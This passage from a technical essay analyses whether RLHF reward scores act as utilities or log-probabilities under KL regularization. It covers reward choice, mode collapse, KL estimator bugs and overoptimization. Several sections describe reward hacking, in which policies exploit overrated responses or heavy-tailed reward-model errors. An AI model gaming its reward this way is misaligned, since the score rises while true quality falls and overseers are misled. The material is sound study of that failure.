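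A more serious limitation for reward models is that the proof starts with a utility. It shows that every utility has a corresponding distribution m, but it doesn't show that log-probabilities learned from data are anyone's utilities. We could convert the Bradley-Terry scores for money into log-probabilities in the same way, and they would still give an extra cent the same value as an extra dollar. Ortega and Braun avoid this problem by requiring more probable events to be more desirable, but that is the assumption in dispute when developers take a score from a classifier or expert text.

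Despite the equivalence, utility and energy can lead to different policies. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) distinguishes maximizing the probability of inputs under a model from matching the model's distribution, and traces the difference to an entropy term. In the example above, m gives the best outcome a probability of about 0.95, so an agent that matches m chooses that outcome about 95% of the time, while an agent that minimizes description length always chooses it.

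### Trading probability against desirability

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory connects probability and utility in another way. It gives each proposition, such as "the answer is correct", both a probability and a desirability. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways pᵢ in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ|p).

Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying certain axioms always have a representation of this kind. One of these axioms, averaging, requires "p or q" to rank between p and q when the two can't both be true. Ortega and Braun's rewards violate this axiom. If coffee and tea each have probability 0.2, each has a reward of log 0.2 = −1.61, but "coffee or tea" has a reward of log 0.4 = −0.92. Under Jeffrey's theory, if coffee and tea are equally desirable, "coffee or tea" is exactly as desirable as either one. Log-probabilities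 can therefore serve as utilities for individual outcomes, but not as desirabilities for groups of outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bolker's representation isn't unique. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. To see why, multiply each proposition's probability by its desirability and call the product its contribution. Contributions add up across mutually exclusive propositions, just as probabilities do. Now add a quarter of each contribution to the corresponding probability, and divide the contribution by the new probability to get a new desirability:

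| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Desirability | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Contribution | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| New probability | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| New desirability | 1.71 | −4 | 0 |

If the old desirability is D, the new one is D/(1 + D/4). This increases with D as long as 1 + D/4 is positive, so the ranking of propositions stays the same. The same preferences fit someone who thinks the answer is probably wrong and someone who thinks it is probably right but dreads an error more.

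This freedom is limited because the new probabilities must remain positive, which is impossible if desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. Independent evidence about the agent's beliefs can also identify its probabilities. For a reward model, held-out labels can provide similar evidence. If 40% of a large sample of similar answers are correct, a probability of 0.4 is calibrated and 0.7 isn't, even though both fit the same preferences.

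### What fixes the reading in practice

What a reward score means depends on what developers trained it to predict and what they use it for, not on its form, since the same score can be written in several forms. Suppose they train a classifier to predict whether answers to math problems are correct, and they care only about the number of correct answers. A correct answer is then worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so an answer's expected utility is its probability of being correct. The log-odds express the same prediction, but they aren't the utility, because a policy can have higher average log-odds than another and still get fewer answers right. For example, a policy whose answers are all correct with probability 0.9 averages 2.20 in log-odds and is right 90% of the time. If half of a policy's answers are correct with probability 0.999 and the other half with probability 0.5, it averages 3.45 in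 log-odds but is right only 75% of the time.

A Bradley-Terry score is trained to predict the outcomes of comparisons. That is enough for best-of-N selection, but developers who maximize the average score also assume that a gap of 2 is worth twice as much as a gap of 1. To justify that assumption, they need evidence from choices among gambles, a good reason to believe that judgments of each response have independent Gumbel noise with equal variance, or a deliberate decision to value responses on the score's scale.

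## What does a KL-regularized policy optimize under each reading?

Direct preference optimization starts from a formula for the optimal KL-regularized policy. The formula's short derivation also shows that maximizing a penalized utility and matching a distribution are the same task.

### From average reward to a target distribution

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − beta Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

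where both sums run over all possible responses. Adding a little probability to response y changes J at a rate of r(y) − beta log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − beta. At the best policy this rate is the same for every response, because otherwise we could raise J by moving probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/beta) over all responses. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that no other policy does as well.

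We can rearrange the formula as r(y) = beta log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + beta log Z and substitute this into J. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

J(π) = beta log Z − beta KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on the policy, so raising the penalized reward is the same as reducing the KL divergence from the policy to π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses probability 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and beta is 1. Then π* gives them probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, and the maximum of J is log Z, or 0.62. A policy that always writes the first response has an average reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 0.69, so its J is 0.31. This is 0.31 below the maximum, and that gap equals the policy's KL divergence from π*.

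Under the utility reading, the reward measures what the developer wants, and the KL term is a penalty for moving away from π₀. Under the energy reading, r(y)/beta + log π₀(y) is a negative energy, and the optimal policy π* is the distribution it defines. The two readings lead to the same policy once r and beta are fixed, but they matter earlier, when the developer chooses which number to use as r. For a model that recognizes good responses, the obvious candidates are the probability p that a response is good, log p, and the log-odds.

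### Which reward samples good responses?

Wang and colleagues choose the target first and then work back to the reward. They want the distribution we would get by sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the good responses. By Bayes' rule, this is

P(y | good) = π₀(y) p(y) / P(good),

where p(y) is the probability that y is good and P(good) is its average under the reference policy. The optimal policy has this form exactly when exp(r(y)/beta) is proportional to p(y). With beta at 1, the reward must therefore be log p(y), plus any constant for the prompt.

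Their Theorem 1 applies this to Bradley-Terry scores. The probability that y is good is then p(y) = sigmoid(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the chosen reference response. The reward to use in training is the logarithm of this probability instead of the raw score.

Suppose the reference policy writes outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and their goodness probabilities are 0.5, 0.99 and 0.999. The three candidate rewards, with beta at 1, give these policies:

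| Reward | exp(r) for A, B, C | Policy for A, B, C | Share of good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 55% |
| log p | 0.5, 0.99, 0.999 | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 60% |
| p | 1.65, 2.69, 2.72 | 0.83, 0.15, 0.02 | 58% |
| Log-odds of p | 1, 99, 999 | 0.04, 0.48, 0.48 | 97% |

We can check the log p policy by counting. Of 1,000 responses from the reference policy, about 445 are good A's, 99 are good B's and 10 are good C's. A's make up 80% of these 554 good responses.

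The log-odds policy writes good responses much more often than the log p policy. The log p policy does worse because a response that one annotator called good may not satisfy the next, and new annotators would still reject half of the A's. A developer who wants a higher share of good responses can lower beta instead of switching to the log-odds reward. With beta at 1/8, the log p reward multiplies each reference probability by p⁸, the chance that eight independent annotators would all call the response good. The policy becomes (0.03, 0.87, 0.09), and 97% of its responses are good.

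Repeated conditioning has the same effect, since conditioning on "good" twice multiplies by p². *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) proves a more general result about models that choose actions by conditioning on a goal. Retraining such a model on its own actions improves its performance, and when actions have predictable outcomes, the retraining is equivalent to lowering the temperature.

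At the same 97%, the log p policy has a KL divergence of 2.0 from the reference policy, compared with 2.5 for the log-odds policy. The extra divergence comes from raising C's probability from 1% to 48%, although C is good only 0.9 percentage points more often than B. Wang and colleagues point out that with raw scores and beta at 1, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the better response about 10 times as likely relative to the other. With log p, the factor is 1.01. The tenfold shift is especially risky if C's score is wrong.

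As with the math problems, the reward p suits a developer who cares only about the share of good responses. It barely changes the policy in the table because p lies between 0 and 1, so with beta at 1 it can't change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by more than a factor of e (about 2.72). Lowering beta to 0.09 gives a policy of (0.03, 0.87, 0.10), which also gets 97% good responses. The rewards p and log p differ more for bad responses. With beta at 1, raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 makes a response 10 times as likely under log p but only 1.009 times as likely under p.

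The choice of reference response also matters, because "good" means beating it. The log-odds of A, B and C are 0, 4.6 and 6.9, which are also their Bradley-Terry scores if the reference response scores 0. If the reference response instead scores 12, all three nearly always lose to it, with probabilities of being good of about 0.000006, 0.0006 and 0.006. These are nearly in the ratio 1 : 99 : 999, so training on the raw Bradley-Terry scores gives almost the same policy as conditioning on beating a response far better than any the model can write.

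### When is the update Bayesian?

Korbak and colleagues argue that all KL-regularized training is better viewed as Bayesian inference than as reinforcement learning. In their account, the reference policy is the prior, π* is the posterior, and the evidence is an event O (for "optimality") with P(O|y) = exp(r(y)). Training then performs variational inference, searching the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. In their clearest example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the posterior is the distribution of the reference model's texts, given that they are inoffensive.

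They support this view with two comparisons. Maximizing the reward without a KL penalty makes a language model repetitive and less fluent. Generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-regularized training. They infer that matching a target explains the success of KL-regularized training. This is a good reason to pay attention to the target, but a target distribution can be useful without being anyone's posterior. They admit that the Bayesian view so far offers little guidance on choosing settings such as beta.

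Ortega asks when the update is literally Bayesian within one fixed probability model of responses and evidence. As we saw with expert text, the reward must then be the pointwise mutual information between the response and the evidence, up to a scale factor and a constant for each context. With "good" as the evidence in our example, this is log(0.5/0.554) = −0.10 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.59 for C. These values are the log p rewards plus 0.59, so the log p reward meets the condition. The log-odds of 0, 4.6 and 6.9 don't meet it, because no scale factor and constant turn them into −0.10, 0.58 and 0.59.

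Using one fixed model also links the updates for different pieces of evidence. The probability of A given "bad" would be 0.998. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of "good" and "bad", must equal the reference probability: 0.554 × 0.80 + 0.446 × 0.998 = 0.89. So a developer who has set the rewards for "good" can't freely choose those for "bad". The updates between responses and verdicts are also symmetric. Learning that a response is good lowers the log-probability that it is A by 0.10, and learning that it is A lowers the log-probability that it is good by the same amount.

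Optimizing the log-odds reward might still amount to conditioning on some event E other than "good". This requires P(E|y) = c × exp(r(y)/beta) for some constant c > 0. Because a probability can't exceed 1, such a constant exists only if the reward has an upper bound. If the bound is M, we can define E as accepting y at random with probability exp((r(y) − M)/beta).

Korbak and colleagues meet this requirement by assuming that the reward is never positive. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that the likelihood interpretation is only informal for unbounded rewards, such as normally distributed ones.

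Log-odds have no upper bound in general, but the highest value among A, B and C is 6.9. The corresponding event accepts A with a probability of 0.1%, B with 9.9% and C with 100%. Sampling from the reference policy and accepting responses with these probabilities would produce the log-odds policy exactly, but would discard 98% of the samples. The event has little to do with whether a response is good, which is the question annotators answered. If many annotators judged a response one after another, the odds, p/(1−p), would be the average number who called it good before the first one called it bad. The log-odds reward multiplies each reference probability by this number, which is 1 for A, 99 for B and 999 for C.

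If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so there is always a highest score. But the event then depends on the response with that score, which may be a glitch. If a fourth output had log-odds of 20, the filter would accept C only about twice in a million tries, although the relative probabilities of A, B and C would stay the same.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes designing rewards to match conditions. Developers would ask people how likely an output is to have some property and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If that isn't possible, the paper recommends a bounded reward, which limits how far the policy can move from the reference model.

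In another of their examples, a camera image gets a reward of 1 if it contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and they describe maximizing this reward as equivalent to conditioning on the image containing a cat. With a KL penalty, the equivalence holds only as beta approaches zero. If 1 in 1,000 of the reference model's images contains a cat, the share rises to 0.27% with beta at 1 and to 96% with beta at 0.1.

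The formula for π* describes the probabilities of outputs, and two very different networks could produce the same probabilities. One could predict text under some condition, while the other could be an agent that pursues high reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. The two networks might behave differently in situations unlike those in training.

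### Rewards that depend on luck

So far, each response has had a fixed reward. If the reward also depends on chance, conditioning and reward maximization can favor different actions.

Suppose a policy chooses between a safe action with a reward of 6 and a gamble with a reward of 0 or 10, each equally likely. The reference policy chooses each action half the time, and beta is 1. The gamble's average reward is 5, so a policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty chooses the safe action e times as often as the gamble, or about 73% of the time.

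We now condition the policy on an event that has probability exp(r − 10), which is certain when the reward is 10. The event has probability exp(−4), or 0.018, after the safe action and 0.5 after the gamble, almost all from the winning outcome. The conditioned policy therefore chooses the gamble 96% of the time.

The difference arises because conditioning on the event changes the probabilities of everything uncertain, including the outcome of the gamble. If the event occurred and the policy gambled, the probability that it won is 99.995%. But the policy can only choose whether to gamble, and it can't change the gamble's odds.

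Hahami and colleagues show that, in general, conditioning replaces an uncertain reward with beta log E[exp(r/beta)], where E is the average over the random outcomes. This value is never below the average reward. For our gamble it is 9.3, compared with 6 for the safe option. A larger beta brings the value closer to the average, but it drops below 6 only when beta is above about 12.

This preference for risk arises when we exponentiate a utility, such as 6 or 10, as if it were a log-probability. Conditioning on "good" doesn't create it. Suppose one response has a known 0.6 chance of being good, and another has a chance of either 1 or 0, with equal probability. The second response's overall chance is 0.5, so the conditioned policy favors the first.

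Even with log p, the reward depends on whether developers average over users before or after taking the logarithm. In the earlier example, a long answer is good with probability 0.2 for the 70% of users who want brevity and 0.9 for the 30% who want thoroughness, for an overall probability of 0.41. The right reward for conditioning is log 0.41, or −0.89. If developers drew a random user for each training example and used that user's log-probability as the reward, the average would be −1.16. This corresponds to a probability of 0.31 and penalizes long answers for dividing users.

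A language model's reward can depend on chance through the result of a web search, a user's next message or an inconsistent grader. Uncertainty about the reward model's errors has the same mathematical form, and conditioning would favor the responses whose scores are least certain. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend reversing the signs, giving −beta log E[exp(−r/beta)], when guarding against such errors. Under this formula, our gamble is worth only 0.7.

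### Why does the target often favor one answer?

Reinforcement learning often leaves a language model with less varied output, a problem called mode collapse. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a way in which trained models depart from Korbak and colleagues' ideal posterior. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the ideal itself is often concentrated. For any two responses,

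log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/beta.

A beta of 0.001 is common. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward one becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that a KL penalty leaves every output with a nonzero probability, but this doesn't support its conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because nobody would ever see a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

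The formula also gives the value of beta at which two responses are equally likely. For B and C, this is about 1.0 with the log-odds reward and 0.004 with p or log p. Below that value, the policy gives C the higher probability. A developer who switches from raw scores to log p without changing beta therefore changes how much a small improvement raises a response's probability.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. On math problems, developers usually give every correct solution a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The last term in the formula is then zero for any two correct solutions, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the value of beta. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy.

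Conditioning the reference policy on "correct" should preserve the ratios between correct answers, so under the probability reading the policy is doing what the developer asked. Preserving those ratios can be a fault when the aim is variety, as when a chemist wants many different candidate molecules or a user wants fresh ideas for a story.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward to give all high-quality responses the same probability. They pick a threshold for quality and an anchor z, which is the response above the threshold with the highest reference probability. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

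r(z) + beta[log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)].

The bonus for rare responses cancels their low reference probability, so each becomes exactly as likely as the anchor. In our example, suppose the reward is log p and only B and C pass the threshold. B is the anchor, and C's reward rises from about 0 to 2.3. The policy becomes (0.69, 0.15, 0.15) with beta at 1 and (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) with beta at 1/8. C is as likely as B because the developer wanted variety, and the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 has no effect.

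In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. With the ordinary reward, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was already more likely under the base model. With the changed reward, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on creative questions. A reward model not used in training scored its answers at 1.17 before training, 1.32 after a standard method and 1.45 with the changed reward. The number of distinct answers per question was 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.25, so the test is better evidence of higher quality than of greater variety.

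Making all good responses equally likely also brings back the problem of duplicates. If one good answer has 100 wordings and another has one, giving every text equal probability makes the first answer 100 times as likely as the second. The method therefore works best where developers can say which outputs count as different, as with molecules.

The formula doesn't fully explain the experiment with 1s and 2s. It predicts that the ratio between the two numbers stays the same as in the base model, not that one number disappears. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a process during training that could explain the disappearance.

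Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong one 0.1. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.9, so each correct answer does 0.1 better than average. Each answer's learning signal is this advantage multiplied by its current probability, or 0.06 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The more common answer's lead therefore grows, even though both earn the same reward. With a KL penalty, the objective has a single optimum, which keeps the two correct answers in the same ratio as in the reference policy. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that this effect makes collapse inevitable even with the penalty. If the penalty is weak, though, training could move well away from the reference ratio before it stops.

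Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. Training minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own responses, whereas the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target's. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that variety is lost because minimizing the reverse KL tends to concentrate the policy on one peak of the target, and it proposes a method that approximates the forward KL instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also argues for alternatives to the reverse KL.

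GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reverse KL behaves this way only when the policy is too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible policy that reaches the optimum matches the target under either forward or reverse KL. They are right about the optimum, but training may stop well short of it, and the direction of the KL could still matter in that case. *SAGE* changes the reference policy to encourage ways of reasoning that the model seldom uses, and keeps the reward and the divergence the same.

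### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another way to keep several good answers is to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward, without exponentiating. Sinha and colleagues credit generative flow networks (GFlowNets) with introducing a way to train for this. Their own method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, which cancels the advantage that common answers have in ordinary training. The policy stops changing when each answer's probability equals its reward divided by the sum of all rewards.

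If p is the reward, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. The optimal KL-regularized policy would be the same if the reward were log p, beta were 1 and the reference policy gave all three outputs equal probability. The only difference from Wang and colleagues' target is that the outputs are no longer weighted by their probabilities under the reference policy.

Proportional sampling treats the reward as an unnormalized probability, so the reward must not be negative. Doubling every reward leaves the policy unchanged, but adding 1 to each changes it to (0.27, 0.36, 0.36). With exponentiated rewards, doubling changes the policy and adding a constant does not. A Bradley-Terry score can be negative and includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so developers must convert it, for example into a goodness probability, before using it for proportional sampling.

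Without a reference policy, poor texts can also dominate the samples because there are so many more of them. If a million poor texts each have a reward of 0.01 and a hundred excellent ones each have a reward of 1, 99% of the samples will be poor. Sampling in proportion to reward works only if bad outputs have rewards very close to zero or the set of possible outcomes is small, such as the final answers to a problem. Sinha and colleagues estimate each outcome's probability from how often it appears in a small group of samples, and this estimate also works only if outcomes repeat.

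The method was tested on a grid with several equally good regions, where the correct distribution is known. In two dimensions, it found all the regions, and its distance from the correct distribution was 89% smaller than with ordinary training. In four dimensions, the distance was only 29% smaller. FlowRL, a competing flow-based method, concentrated on one region, as ordinary training did.

### Does training follow the stated objective?

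These targets all assume that the training code applies the same KL penalty as the formula. Computing the penalty exactly would require summing over every possible response, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that an estimate can be correct on average and still update the policy in the wrong direction.

Developers can estimate the KL divergence by computing either of two quantities for each token and adding up the results. Let ρ be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the current policy's probability. The first estimate, K1, is −log ρ. The second, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ, which varies less from sample to sample. Both average to the true KL divergence when the samples come from the current policy.

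When the policy changes, the average of a KL estimate changes because each sample's estimate changes and because the chance of drawing each sample changes. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the effect of the changing sampling probabilities, while adding it to the loss captures only the effect of the changing estimates. For K1, the effect of the changing estimates averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward is enough to give the correct gradient.

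| Estimate | Where developers put it | Average gradient of the penalty | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

The last row describes GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. For single-token outputs, the gradient of its penalty equals the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the forward KL from the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues also remark that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

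With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is beta π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With beta at 1 and log p as the reward, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.77, 0.21 and 0.02, close to the 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 that the reverse KL gives. With the log-odds reward, it gives 0.13, 0.04 and 0.83, while the reverse KL gives 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48. The log p reward is thus much less sensitive to which KL is used, at least in our example.

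Putting K3 in the reward does more damage. For single-token outputs, the gradient of the resulting penalty is the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient. Training therefore pushes the forward KL up, which discourages outputs that are common under the reference policy. This probably explains the collapse.

Shah and colleagues trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition math. The setup with the correct gradient gave better results on math and on college-level science questions outside the training data. But its gradient is correct only when the responses are sampled from the current policy. Many large training systems save time by generating responses with a slightly older copy of the model, and then none of the four setups gives the correct gradient.

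## How does the reading change overoptimization?

Overoptimization still limits how long developers can train on preference data. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models for clinical counseling and creative writing against a preference reward model. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

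With outputs A, B and C, the log-odds reward changed the policy much more than p or log p did. The larger change helps if the scores are right. We can make one score wrong to see what happens otherwise.

### One overrated response

Suppose the reward model gives C a 0.999 probability of being good, but the true probability is 0.2. Its probabilities for A and B, 0.5 and 0.99, are correct. The reference policy generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, so 55% of its responses are good. The table gives the true share of good responses for the optimal KL-regularized policy under each reward.

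| Beta | Reward log p | Reward p | Reward log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 56% | 68% |
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 89% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 83% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With each reward, lowering beta from a very high value first raises the share of good responses above 55%, then brings it down to 20%, the true quality of C. With the log-odds reward, most of the rise has happened by the time beta reaches 2. The fall doesn't show up in the reward model's probabilities. With the log-odds reward and beta at 0.5, they imply that 99.8% of the policy's responses are good, but only 27% are.

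The log-odds reward does worse even when each reward gets its best beta. It peaks at 69%, with beta near 1.6, while log p and p both peak at 91%, with beta below 0.1. Comparing the columns at the same beta is a little unfair to the log-odds, because their gaps are larger, so the same beta means stronger optimization.

The difference comes from the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. A good policy has to favor B over A without favoring C over B. In log-odds, B is ahead of A by 4.6 and C is ahead of B by 2.3, so any beta small enough to replace A with B also makes C much more likely. The gap between A and B is 75 times the gap between B and C in log p, and 54 times in p, so a wide range of betas can replace A with B and leave C rare. Bounding the reward delays the failure but doesn't remove it, because C still has the highest score.

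The reward log p has an upper limit but no lower one, so it protects only against errors at high scores. If the reward model gave a terrible response a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.001, its log-odds would be too high by 6.9 and its log p by 6.2, which is nearly as bad. The reward p would be too high by only 0.5. Both p and log p also have a drawback when the scores are right, because an outstanding response gets hardly more reward than a good one.

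### When all the labels agree

C's score was wrong, but log-odds can also become extreme because there are so few labels. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that maximize the average of an increasing function of the preference probability, minus the usual KL penalty. If the function is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the one that both RLHF and DPO aim for.

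Suppose annotators always prefer y to y′. The log-odds are then infinite, so the optimal policy never produces y′, however large beta is. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is finite. Going from an even split between the two responses to always producing y adds only 0.69 to the divergence.

Small groups of annotators often agree unanimously, even though the whole population rarely does. If 80% of people prefer y, the true log-odds are 1.39, but three annotators will all choose y 51% of the time, and the log-odds fitted to their labels will then be infinite. With one label per pair, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%, so the fitted log-odds are always infinite.

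Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), in which a response's reward is simply its probability of beating a randomly drawn opponent. Suppose y and y′ are the only possible opponents, equally likely, and a response has an even chance against itself. If 80% of people prefer y, the rewards are 0.65 and 0.35, a gap of 0.3. If the labels wrongly show 100%, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.5. With beta at 0.1 and a reference policy that splits evenly, this error raises the probability of y from 95.3% to 99.3%, so the policy still occasionally writes y′.

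Like DPO, IPO trains the policy directly on comparisons. Its loss for a winner y₁ and a loser y₂ is

(log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] − 1/(2 beta))².

With beta at 0.1, IPO training widens the gap between the two log-ratios to 5 and then stops, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. When labels for a pair conflict 80 to 20, IPO's targets of 5 and −5 average to 3, which is the preference rate's margin over one half (0.3) divided by beta. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO only on small problems with a few possible actions, so their case for using IPO on language models is mainly theoretical.

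Their argument also explains why ordinary RLHF suffers less from unanimous labels than it should in theory. Its separate reward model would need an infinite gap between the scores of y and y′ to fit such labels perfectly, and regularization keeps the gap much smaller. If reward model training stops when the gap is 4, and beta is 2, the policy still gives y′ a probability of 12%. Underfitting the labels therefore keeps the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, but stopping its training early can give some of the same protection.

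### Rare responses with extreme scores

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from a wrong score by keeping the policy near responses the reward model can score accurately. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. They find that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare under the reference policy.

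The distribution of a score U has a heavy tail if P(U > t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential as t grows, meaning that e^(at) P(U > t) goes to infinity for every positive a. If scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail and a finite mean, some policy has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as we like. The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to about c/t. As t grows, the increase in average score stays at about c or more, while the divergence shrinks to zero.

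For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If the responses score above a million, one in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, so that a score exceeded t with probability e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

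If true utility has a light (non-heavy) tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence must have almost the same average utility as the reference policy. Together, the two results describe what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, in which the average score can be enormous while the policy is no better than before training. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The results don't require V and X to be independent, but they show only that such policies exist, and training might end up at a different one.

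The result for light tails is more encouraging but needs stronger assumptions. If V and X are independent with light tails, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true utility grows without limit as beta goes to zero. For very small beta, the tails must also shrink faster than every exponential, as a normal distribution's do. Because exp((V + X)/beta) is the product of exp(V/beta) and exp(X/beta), independence lets optimization raise V as if there were no error. If V is normal with variance 1 and X is normal with variance 4, the optimal policy raises the average of V by 1/beta and that of X by 4/beta. Four fifths of the gain in score is then error, but average true utility still rises as beta shrinks.

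If the error isn't independent of true quality, light tails aren't enough to ensure that optimization improves quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality, V, is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but its variance is 4 for responses within one unit of average quality and zero for all others. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an exceptional one. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the responses above it returns to zero, the average for all responses. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that stronger optimization of a learned reward eventually lowered true quality.

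Similar failures can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove this for a policy that samples from the reference distribution and keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average utility of the accepted responses returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. So conditioning on a high score might not raise the share of good responses, even though conditioning on a response being good does so by definition.

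Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One had 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed, which indicates light tails. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

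They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. With heavy tails, a policy could raise its score far more with much less divergence. Both models are small and old by current standards, and no search can cover every possible text. Still, errors that depend on quality probably cause more of the overoptimization seen in practice than heavy tails do.

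A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed exploit if the bound applies to each score before averaging. If we apply a sigmoid to every score, a response the policy writes 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average. Applying the sigmoid to the average score instead would make things worse, because a rare extreme response could push the result close to its maximum while barely increasing the KL divergence. A bound can also misrepresent the goal. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose true profits are heavy-tailed. If developers clipped its reward, the agent would learn to ignore very large gains and losses.

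### A penalty that grows faster

Developers can also leave the score unbounded and strengthen the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a chi-squared penalty, which averages the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), while the KL penalty averages the logarithm of that ratio. If the policy makes a response 100 times as likely as π₀ does, each sample of that response contributes 4.6 to the KL average and 100 to the chi-squared average.

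With both penalties, the optimal policy satisfies

r(y) = beta(z + log z) + constant,

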